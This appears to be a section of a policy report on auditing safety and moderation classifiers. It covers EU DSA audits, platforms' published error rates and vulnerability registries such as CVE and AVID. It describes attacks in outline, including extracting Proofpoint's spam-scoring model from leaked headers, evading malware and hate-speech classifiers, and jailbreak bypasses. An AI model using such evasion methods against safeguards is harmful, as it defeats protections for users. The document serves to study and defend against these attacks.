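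An auditor may be able to design tests but not run them. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. Across twelve African projects and three joint exercises, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed tests but did not control the necessary computing power, funding or model access were never more than partly independent. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. Even so, an institute in Kenya's position may be unable to repeat its test after the next model release.

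One weakness of AEF-1 is that evaluators wrote it for themselves. SecureBio helped develop the standard and describes in detail how it complies, but readers have to take this self-assessment on trust, much as they would a developer's.

Even an auditor who satisfies every condition usually needs the operator's permission. Terms of service can forbid adversarial testing, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. The measures that deter attackers also stop auditors, because a test of a safety classifier looks like an attack. If an operator closes every account after ten blocked requests, an auditor who needs 3,000 harmful requests to show that the miss rate is below 0.1% will use up 300 accounts, and opening that many may break the terms.

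## Audits required by law

Most outside auditors need the operator's permission, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to hire an auditor every year and give it access to their systems. These services must also publish error figures for their automated moderation. However, the DSA sets no minimum accuracy, and auditors tested algorithms very little in the first round.

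### The yearly audit, step by step

The audit requirement applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each pays for its own audit (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules.

The platform chooses the auditor, which must be independent and competent to assess both risk management and algorithms. Article 37 of the DSA bars fees that depend on the result. It also bars firms that sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. The European Commission counts even a one-off test of a moderation system for the platform's internal use as such a service, so a specialist laboratory that tested the platform's classifier during that period cannot be its auditor. The rule does not exclude the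 accounting firm that audits the platform's finances, and that firm can subcontract other specialists.

Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance, and all its past measurements. The auditor can then demand access to data, computer systems, test environments, staff and contractors, including the companies that supply human moderators. The rules therefore entitle the auditor to far more than the scores available to the researchers who audited five commercial moderation services.

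For each legal obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level of confidence must explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists what the report must contain.

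A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt an implementation report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

On this timetable, the findings are fairly old when they appear. Google's 2025 audits covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the second round of reports came out in late November 2025. The reports therefore described Google's systems as they had been six to eighteen months earlier, and a company can replace a classifier several times in that period. The third round should follow in late 2026 if the platforms keep the same schedule.

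The overall opinion is almost useless for comparing platforms. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, every platform except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion in the first round of audits. In the second, 19 of 21 published opinions were negative. KPMG's *Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) puts the share of negative findings at only 6%, down from 11% a year earlier, but it evidently counts conclusions on individual obligations. A platform with 60 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 2% of the time.

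### The error figures platforms must publish

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Each company initially chose its own format, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires a common template for data from July 2025 onwards. The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

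The template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. They must also describe how they calculated the figures and justify their choice of indicators. This is much better than a single company-wide percentage.

The template calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally, because recall calculated only on removed items would always be 100%. Calculating recall requires an estimate of the violating items that stayed up, and the instructions do not specify how a platform should look for them. They do require a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. But exposure counts views rather than posts, so it can't simply be combined with the number of removals to give recall.

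The language breakdown means that a proper measurement requires a lot of labelling. If each estimate of recall takes about 140,000 labelled posts, as it would at a prevalence of 0.1%, covering 24 official languages takes almost 3.4 million for one classifier. Stratified sampling would reduce the work, but small languages would still be difficult. Images without relevant text or speech don't count towards any language.

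Averages across different kinds of content can also hide serious errors. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, before the new template applied. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Meta's totals.

| Type of violation | Removed | Removed automatically | Automatic share | Share of all automatic removals |
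|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% | 56% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% | 14% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% | 2.3% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% | 1.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% | 0.4% |
| All violations, including others | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% | 100% |

More than half of the automatic removals are for spam, so an overall error rate would mostly describe Facebook's spam filter. Even if every automatic removal for hateful conduct were a mistake, that would add only 2.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. The numbers also include removals by software that matches copies of known content, which has different weaknesses from a classifier.

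The automatic share is a percentage of removals, not of all violating posts, so it does not measure recall. People made 89% of the removal decisions for violence and incitement, sometimes after a classifier had sent them the post. If all the removals were correct, automation on its own removed at most 11% of the violating posts in this category. The true share is lower if Facebook missed any violations, because the table does not include those posts.

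### When auditors have to run tests

The European Commission's audit rules describe demanding tests of algorithms, but mostly in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a regulation without creating duties. According to one recital, audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for instance to reproduce a platform's accuracy figures independently. It also mentions adversarial testing and tests on the live system.

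The binding articles are weaker. For every obligation, the auditor must test the platform's internal controls, such as a rule that staff review a classifier's error rate each month, and analyse information about compliance, including information about algorithms. But the auditor must test an algorithm directly only if they have reasonable doubts or decide that the chosen method needs such a test. An auditor who finds the platform's documents convincing can therefore avoid testing the classifier.

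Published error figures get somewhat stronger protection, because the auditor must assess whether the information that the DSA requires a platform to publish is free from material errors and omissions. To check a claimed precision of 97.6% to within one percentage point, an auditor would need people to re-label about 900 randomly chosen automatic decisions, which is a small job for a large accounting firm. The auditor would also have to state in advance how large a discrepancy counts as material, and justify the sample size in the report.

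These rules can extend to safety classifiers. The European Commission expects auditors to examine the controls on applications built on large language models, such as a chat function, when the audited platform deploys them. The audit would therefore cover a chatbot inside a designated social network where the chatbot is relevant to the network's legal duties. It would not cover a developer's separate chatbot service unless the Commission designated that service too.

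### What the first auditors checked

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) examined most of the first-round reports, which came out at the end of 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X.

He found no sign that the auditors had run broad empirical tests, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content and recording its response. For one of Facebook's duties, EY described inspecting "a submission" and confirming that the sender received an automatic receipt. For YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses what to show each user, EY inspected documents and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched Google's public description.

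Accountants often test an automated control only once, reasoning that software treats every case alike. This is sensible for software that issues receipts but not for a classifier, because one correct decision is compatible with almost any error rate. Reading the code doesn't help much either, since a classifier's behaviour depends mainly on what it learned from its training data.

In its report on YouTube, EY also states that it offers no opinion or assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. He was writing about recommender systems, but moderation classifiers are algorithmic systems too. A positive conclusion in such a report therefore gives no assurance that the platform's classifiers work well.

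The European Commission gives Articles 14, 15, 34 and 35 as examples of provisions under which auditors may need to examine moderation systems. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on the main duties under three of them: clear rules for users (Article 14), assessing risks to society (Article 34) and reducing those risks (Article 35). The gaps did not include Article 15, on transparency reports, but that article only requires Facebook to publish its error rates, while Article 35 requires it to take effective action against risks. An auditor who examines only compliance with Article 15 can therefore approve a report that accurately discloses very poor performance.

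FTI's audit of X was more critical. The Commission had already opened an investigation into X's risk assessments, but FTI audited them anyway and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out robustly. It also applied readability tests to X's terms of service and named the standard it used. Neither check measured a classifier's errors, but the audit shows that the rules allowed firmer judgements than EY and KPMG made.

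Later reports give more structure to the results. An appendix to X's 2025 audit report lists each test procedure with its timing and result. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its Play app store uses a separate rating for partial failures the company has already remedied, which makes findings easier to follow from year to year.

### A published error rate, worked through

TikTok has published some of the most precise-looking figures. The trade news site Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025. The platform's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of the automated decisions were confirmed as correct.

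If the 93.8% refers to the removals, TikTok made about 105 million of them automatically. The remaining 2.4% of those decisions is about 2.5 million. The meaning of that number depends on how TikTok confirmed a decision.

If trained reviewers re-labelled a random sample of automatic removals, the 97.6% would be an estimate of precision, as judged by TikTok's staff against TikTok's rules. An outside auditor could then repeat the review, and the main uncertainty would be whether the reviewers made the same mistakes as the classifier.

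Suppose TikTok treated a decision as correct unless someone appealed it successfully. If users appealed 5% of the automatic removals, or about 5.3 million, TikTok would have reversed almost half of those appealed to reach 2.5 million errors. Nobody would have checked the other 100 million. If a tenth of those were wrong, total errors would be about 12.5 million and precision would be 88%, but the published figure would still be 97.6%.

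Neither method measures recall. TikTok's moderation system as a whole caught about 78% of violations if it missed 30 million violating items, and about 27% if it missed 300 million. The 97.6% would be the same in both cases because it covers only items the automated systems acted on. Appeals don't reveal the missed items either, because a user whose harmful video stays up has no reason to appeal.

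User reports reveal some false negatives, which successful appeals against removal cannot do. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 user notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU, and about 121,000 of them led to removal for breaking Facebook's own rules. That content was still online when users reported it. The number of missed posts is hard to estimate from these figures because several notices can concern the same post, and many people who see a harmful post never report it.

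### Procedure, performance and who pays

Holznagel mainly criticizes the auditors for checking whether platforms had followed a process instead of judging the outcome. EY, for example, examined how YouTube scored its risks, but apparently did not assess the risks itself. He also objects that EY adopted the platforms' own definitions of vague legal terms. Facebook interpreted the duty to decide appeals in a "timely" way as a duty to decide them within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours.

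The auditors gave reasons for their caution. EY's contract with Meta left legal interpretation to the company. EY explained the gaps in the Facebook audit by saying that it lacked enough evidence for a conclusion, because the Commission's investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. The disclaimer on algorithms was based on their inherent limitations, including the possibility that they repeat their programmers' biases.

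The first reason has some support in the rules. The European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the conclusion is still "positive with comments". Holznagel replies that the benchmarks should supply only compatible metrics, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. His legal argument is strong, but the regulation is unclear enough that cautious firms can defend the other reading.

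The other two reasons are less convincing for classifiers. An auditor can measure how many of Facebook's automatic removals were wrong without knowing how an investigation will end, and the possibility that an algorithm will make repeated errors is a reason to measure them.

The Commission's reply to such complaints is, in effect, that its rules describe audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators, who can also open investigations. Zornetta (2026) likewise treats auditors as one part of a multi-layered transparency framework. This is reasonable as long as the layers remain separate. When auditors stop work because regulators are investigating, only one of the two layers is left where the concerns are greatest.

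The second criticism is that each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result stops a platform from paying extra for a good report, but it can still hire a different firm the following year. X did so after FTI's relatively critical audit. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X and AliExpress were the only two of 19 services to change auditors between the first and second rounds.

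The timing looks bad, but one case cannot show that X replaced FTI because of FTI's findings. Eighteen of the 19 services received at least one negative conclusion in the first round, and at least 16 of those kept their auditor, so a negative conclusion alone does not usually lead a service to replace its auditor. A more plausible worry is that auditors keep their clients by avoiding the hardest questions, which would fit the disclaimers and gaps that Holznagel found. The rules restrict the platform's influence on the auditor's methods, but they don't require the auditor to choose a demanding method.

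### Minimum accuracy and registered auditors

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, a technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. Until those standards are in place, Ofcom cannot accredit any technology and so cannot order its use.

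In a consultation that opened in December 2024, Ofcom proposed an audit of evidence about each technology and considered adding independent performance tests. A developer can submit good results from its own data that do not hold on other data, as Jigsaw did for Perspective. An independent test on unpublished data would expose this. Accreditation would still apply to the technology as tested, and a service that set a different threshold could have a very different error rate.

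California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report misconduct by them. Such a register could help address auditors' lack of independence, but it would not by itself require anyone to test a safety classifier.

### Whether audits improve classifiers

There is no good evidence yet that legally required audits reduce classifier errors. KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA, found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. This is encouraging for compliance with the DSA as a whole, but a platform can turn a negative conclusion into a positive one by publishing a missing document or rewriting its terms of service. Auditors also differ in strictness, so changing auditors can change the result.

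The published error rates are also a poor measure of progress. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous six months. Accuracy for the second half of 2025 was reported as 97.6%, which would mean that the error rate had tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. Over the same period, the reported number of removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million. A change in what the figures cover is a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in quality, and it would hide any effect the audit had.

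A useful study would measure a classifier in the same way before and after an auditor criticised it, and compare it with similar classifiers that received no criticism. The new template makes this easier because platforms must report on each system separately, describe their method and keep the reports public for five years. But the largest platforms report only twice a year, so by October 2026 the template had produced at most two sets of figures for each. Researchers would also need recall estimated from content that the classifier let through, because a platform could improve its published precision by raising its threshold and removing only the most obvious violations, which would leave more harmful content online.

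## Vulnerability registries and what they record

A vulnerability registry lists individual weaknesses so that anyone who uses an affected product can look them up, whereas an audit report describes one company's systems over a year. CVE, a registry for ordinary software, has been available to security teams since 1999, but it contains very little about classifiers.

### From a software flaw to a patch

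A researcher who finds a flaw in a web server needs an organisation that can assign CVE identifiers to get it onto the CVE list. There are more than 530 of these organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026), and many are software companies that handle flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation whose remit fits best, often the supplier, is the first to decide whether to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body has another organisation assign the identifier.

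A CVE record describes the flaw and lists the affected products and versions. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database adds a CWE type and a CVSS score. The CWE type names the kind of mistake, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Many CVEs can share one type. The CVSS base score rates severity from 0 to 10 by combining four ratings of how easy the flaw is to exploit with four ratings of the damage, including harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

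Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, describe how defenders use these records. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a company's network, a lookup shows that CVE-2017-9788 affects it, and the security team installs a newer version. When US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means the flaw has a CVE identifier. The scores help teams decide what to fix first, though teams are not supposed to set priorities by the base score alone. They need some way to choose because the list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

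This routine works when a flaw belongs to an identifiable version of a product and the user can do something about it. Classifier flaws often fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint Email Protection is a commercial filter that screens a company's incoming email. In 2019 it could write details of its spam scoring into each email's headers, technical lines that most readers never see. An outsider could obtain these details when a customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages with the headers attached.

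Researchers collected these scores and trained their own model to imitate Proofpoint's, a technique called model extraction. Someone with a copy can test any number of emails in private, learn what the filter favours, and send only emails likely to score well. The researchers presented their work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. On March 30, 2020, MITRE, the US organisation that leads the CVE programme, published the vulnerability as CVE-2019-20634.

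The record's description names Email Protection "through 2019-09-08". But the fields for vendor, product, version and weakness type all contain "n/a", so a scanner relying on this record alone could not match it to a customer's system.

The record gives a CVSS score of 3.7, which is in the "low" band. The score adds a part for ease of exploitation to a part for impact. The first is 8.22 × 0.85 (the attack works over a network) × 0.44 (its complexity is high) × 0.85 (the attacker needs no account) × 0.85 (no user has to do anything), or 2.22. The second is 6.42 × 0.22 (a low loss of confidentiality), or 1.41. The sum is 3.63, which CVSS rounds up to 3.7.

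This score counts only the leaked information. The record also mentions the attacker's goal of delivering malicious emails, but the assessor rated the harm to integrity as "none". Counting the manipulated spam scores as a low loss of integrity would have given a score of 4.8, or 6.5 for a high loss. Both are in the "medium" band.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gave the same base score and listed every version of Email Protection as affected, but disputed how much the copy would help an attacker. According to the company, the copied engine detects only spam, not viruses or malware, and the researchers modelled an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also use a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient. Customers who followed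 its setup advice, it added, would not have sent out the returned messages.

None of these objections shows that the copying failed. The point about the newer engine is the most persuasive, because a copy built from one recipient's scores may predict another's poorly. Frequent updates are less reassuring, since most of what the copy has learned can still be valid after an update. Neither the CVE record nor Proofpoint's reply includes the share of crafted emails that got through, with or without the newer engine, so customers could not judge the risk.

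To stop the leak, Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses and offered another that removes the scoring header without making the filter less effective. These repairs are unusually easy for a classifier flaw because they require no retraining. But they also don't change how the classifier scores mail, so an attacker who already had a copy of the classifier could keep using it until the model had changed enough.

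### A malware classifier and a general warning

Skylight Cyber, a security company, found a way to change the output of Cylance's malware classifier by manipulating files. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, published a note about the flaw in 2019. But Cattell and colleagues report that it did not receive a CVE identifier.

A leak from a spam filter got an identifier, but a weakness in a malware detector did not. This may be because leaked scores are a loss of confidentiality, which the CVE definition covers, while a missed file resembles the ordinary errors that any classifier makes. The CVE Program's 2024 rules advise against treating a detection bypass as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. These rules came too late to explain the Cylance decision,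 but they would count against a similar report today.

In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a much broader note, VU#425163. It warns that an attacker can cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its mistakes. The note has no CVE identifier either.

The weakness list does have a type for such attacks, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle inputs an attacker has altered. It would apply when a hate speech classifier misses a disguised slur, or when small changes to an image hide its content from a classifier. Spring and colleagues compared the CWE list with a catalogue of 11 kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning and found that CWE-1039 matched only one. Model theft was among the ten without a type in 2020. CWE-1039 would therefore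 fit the crafted emails in the Proofpoint case but not the model copying that made them possible.

### Counting the classifier entries

As of September 2022, Musser, Lohn and colleagues knew of only one CVE for a flaw in a machine-learning model, the Proofpoint case (*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two. The second, CVE-2023-29374, let an attacker run code by exploiting a language model and is much closer to an ordinary software flaw.

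Both counts depend on which flaws are included. Spring and colleagues point to CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, but if the fault was in the model, the count for 2022 should be at least two. Both counts also leave out coding errors in machine-learning software such as TensorFlow, which the CVE system handles easily.

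A current count must make the same distinctions across far more records. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used several AI agents to sort disclosures from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: vulnerabilities unrelated to AI, vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. Only the last group is comparable with the earlier counts, and even that group can include attacks on chatbots and other systems that are not classifiers.

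Under the rules, the type of technology, including cloud services and machine learning, cannot be the sole reason for giving or refusing an identifier. In practice, two other criteria keep most flaws in safety classifiers off the list. OpenAI (2025), which can assign identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses" because it treats them as safety problems, to be reported through other channels. It also generally assigns no identifier to flaws on its own servers, where it runs its chatbots and their safeguards.

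OpenAI may have made the second exclusion because customers cannot patch a server they do not control. But the CVE rules also recommend an identifier when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others need to assess their risk. A company that built a children's app on a hosted safety classifier would want to know that the classifier had been missing sexual content for a month, even if the developer had since fixed the flaw.

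The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1 describe a draft guide to when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. The working group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models. Board members asked for a precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, which the Cylance case and VU#425163 make difficult.

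The volume of reports has since become a more urgent problem. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by the time of Cybersecurity Dive's 2026 article, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) record that participants' workloads had increased sharply. The CVE Program therefore has good reason not to take on thousands of classifier errors as well.

### Registries built for AI

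Three other registries accept AI problems that CVE does not. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest to CVE. Contributors submit weaknesses in models, data and systems, and each weakness gets an identifier and a short description. AVID groups them under security, ethics and performance, so it can include bias and poor accuracy as well as attacks. One report concerns a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" was biased by the country named. This would be a poor fit for CVE because no attacker is involved, but such errors matter in a moderation classifier.

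AVID is small and has grown slowly. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries in it, with 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. They also found ten reports of concrete cases, two from 2025.

MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' goals and techniques, such as poisoning training data or altering inputs to evade a classifier, and illustrates them with case studies. A security team can use it to plan tests, but cannot learn from it whether the team's own product is vulnerable. Most of the early case studies came from research rather than crime. Musser and colleagues found that only one of the 15 available in September 2022 resembled a real attack of a kind that researchers in the field study. In that case, users corrupted the training data of Tay, a chatbot.

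The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near-harms after the event. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026. Nearly every entry gives the date, the system, the organisation said to have deployed it and the people affected. Contributors fill in the optional fields, including the technical cause, much less consistently. The database relies on public reports, so it is more likely to include a single wrongful removal that makes the news than a large number that nobody writes about.

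These collections overlap, so adding their totals together would count some research more than once. AVID (2023) lists the Proofpoint flaw as AVID-2023-V009 and labels it an ATLAS case study, so the same research appears in CVE, ATLAS and AVID. AVID files it under "adversarial example", though its scheme also has categories for model theft and information leaks. The entry's description does not mention the email headers either, so readers must follow the links to learn what a customer could change.

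### Should a model have its own CVE?

Spring and colleagues examined this question with two thought experiments. In the first, they imagined giving a CVE identifier to gradient descent, the algorithm in VU#425163. The rules in force in 2020 seemed to require one. But CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and because some models trained with gradient descent help to steer cars, it scored the maximum of 10.0. No company owns the algorithm, and scanners cannot detect which products depend on it. There was also no known fix, so organisations that must fix every CVE promptly would have had one they could not close. Several of the CERT analysts who discussed the case preferred to treat the problem as a type of weakness.

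The second experiment gave the identifier to a trained model. Spring and colleagues used the example of a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known object detectors. A trained model has a version and may stay in use for years, so a record can include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. However, attackers at the time could defeat any model whose defences they knew, so every model would be released with an open CVE. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred new records a year and made no firm recommendation. They hoped that shared identifiers would at least get machine-learning researchers and security teams talking.

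An identifier for the algorithm would have been almost useless to Proofpoint's customers, because they would have learned that classifiers can be copied if they reveal their scores, but not which settings to change. An identifier for the trained model would have quickly gone out of date, because Proofpoint changes its spam rules every five minutes. The actual CVE helped because it identified a product with a leak that customers could close.

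NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both questions is almost always no, because attacks such as model extraction work on any model that an attacker can query freely. The fault is then in the application that allowed unlimited queries or revealed too much detail. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for a model whose training data someone deliberately poisoned to create a hidden trigger.

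The Proofpoint case, CVE-2019-20634, supports NVIDIA's argument. The classifier scored emails as intended, and other classifiers that expose their scores are open to the same kind of copying, so the flaw was neither a malfunction of the model nor unique to it. The application exposed the scores in email headers. Writers on the subject cite the CVE as the first for a machine-learning model, but NVIDIA would assign this kind of flaw to the application.

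The argument is much weaker for a bypass of a safety classifier. NVIDIA says that when a hostile input fools a model, the application has failed to detect the input. But detecting hostile inputs is the classifier's job, so a reliable bypass can be a failure at its intended function. A bypass can also be specific to one version. Developers such as Meta release the weights of their guardrail models for others to run, and a company using an older version would benefit from knowing that a certain disguise defeats it and that the next version fixes the problem. The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions could then be yes, though the CVE rule on detection bypass would still be an obstacle.

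Cattell and colleagues propose a separate disclosure system for such cases, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The developer first publishes what the model is for, how well it should perform and which problems the developer does not intend to fix. A user who finds that the model contradicts this description submits example inputs and the outputs it should not have given. The developer may reject the report, for instance because the examples are a biased sample, and the user can then appeal to an independent panel, which may inspect confidential data. If the report succeeds, the disclosure system stores the examples and periodically reruns them, in case a later version of the model brings the flaw back.

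This depends on the published performance figures. One of the proposal's examples is a malware classifier that should miss no more than 10% of malicious files. If a customer picks 200 malicious files at random and the classifier misses 22, the result is consistent with that limit. If it misses 35, the result is about three and a half standard errors above the 20 misses expected at a 10% rate, which is hard to attribute to chance.

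For the Proofpoint flaw, the researchers would have had to submit their crafted emails and show that the results contradicted a published claim. Proofpoint could have replied that crafted emails are not a fair sample of spam. The panel should reject that defence, because Cattell and colleagues say that a report on a spam filter becomes valuable when it describes an easy method of evasion. No existing record of the case shows whether frequent rule updates defeat the attack. Running the emails again after each update would also have tested this.

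The proposal's main weakness is that the developer writes the standard. A vendor could declare all disguised text out of scope, and a report of a disguised slur would then be rejected. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the scope expand to cover common uses of a model. The panel would also need money, expert members and access to companies' data, and in 2024 the system's planned pilot had not yet taken place.

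Participants in the 2022 workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report thought that existing security processes could be extended to AI without creating separate ones. The Proofpoint case suggests they were right about leaks and faulty applications. But the later CVE rule excludes most detection bypasses, which are the main security problem for a moderation classifier, so these bypasses need to be recorded elsewhere.

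### What a classifier record should contain

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four ways in which flaws in machine learning tend to differ from ordinary software flaws. Repairs are often only partial. Suppliers may leave systems vulnerable because they cannot or will not repair them. A flaw may affect only one user's version of a model. Published attacks often fail when someone else tries them. A record with only a description and a severity score leaves out most of what a user needs to know about such a flaw.

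The table shows what the three descriptions of the Proofpoint flaw provide in their own text.

| Field | MITRE's CVE record | Proofpoint's reply | AVID's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or claim that the system violated | None | None | None |
| Version or date | Up to September 8, 2019 | All versions | None for the product |
| What the attacker needs | Scores from email headers | Scores from returned messages | A copy of the model |
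| Reproduction rate | None | None | None |
| Available fix | None | Two settings | None |
| Measured effect of the fix on the attack | None | None | None |

The policy field should quote the rule or performance claim in force at the time, since a new policy can change the correct label. For a hosted classifier, the record should list the service, the date and any settings the user chose, including the threshold.

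The record should give the number of attempts as well as the percentage that succeeded. If 18 of 20 altered posts get past a classifier, the reproduction rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The finder should also run the 20 original posts through the classifier. If 17 of those get through too, the classifier misses this kind of content anyway and the alteration adds little. The record should explain how the finder chose the posts, because reporting only 20 successes picked from 2,000 attempts would overstate the rate.

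To measure the effect of a fix, the developer should run three sets of inputs through the old and new versions: the reported examples, new variations on them, and ordinary acceptable content. Suppose that after a fix only 1 of the 20 reported posts gets through, but 12 of 20 new variations do, and the false-positive rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.4%. A record marked "fixed" would not show that the evasion method still works or that the classifier now wrongly flags four more of every thousand acceptable posts.

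Some of this information could help attackers, so a registry can publish the rates and affected versions and restrict the examples to developers and approved testers. Developers' report forms could collect most of these fields at the start. A severity rating would help users set priorities once there is an agreed scale for jailbreaks.

### Evidence that registries help

No study cited here measures whether a registry entry made a classifier more accurate or harder to evade. The most direct evidence of any benefit comes from Proofpoint, which responded to the CVE by publishing a reply and the two protective settings, giving customers advice they could use. But nobody reported how many customers changed their settings, or whether fewer crafted emails got through afterwards.

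Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for optimism about classifier registries. CSET credits established disclosure practices with shortening the time between discovery and repair in many cases. But those practices include much more than a public list, and they depend on matching a flaw to a version and having a patch. A classifier registry without usable version and fix fields would lose much of that benefit.

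Underreporting would also make any effect hard to detect. Musser and colleagues found that organisations rarely share what they know about attacks on their AI systems, and several workshop participants saw strong incentives against disclosure because such flaws attract so much attention. With 40 public entries, AVID is too small for its influence to be visible in industry-wide error rates. A more practical study would track individual flaws by running the same stored examples against successive classifier versions. It would compare flaws with a public record to similar ones that developers had learned of only in private.

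## How flaws are reported and rewarded

Before a registry can list a flaw, the person who found it has to report it to someone who can fix it. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected companies privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Every step is harder when a classifier flaw can be exploited only some of the time.

### From finder to fix

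A tester who finds a phrasing that gets harmful requests past a safety classifier one time in five first needs to check whether the developer accepts such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no public reporting channel, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Those 48 were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

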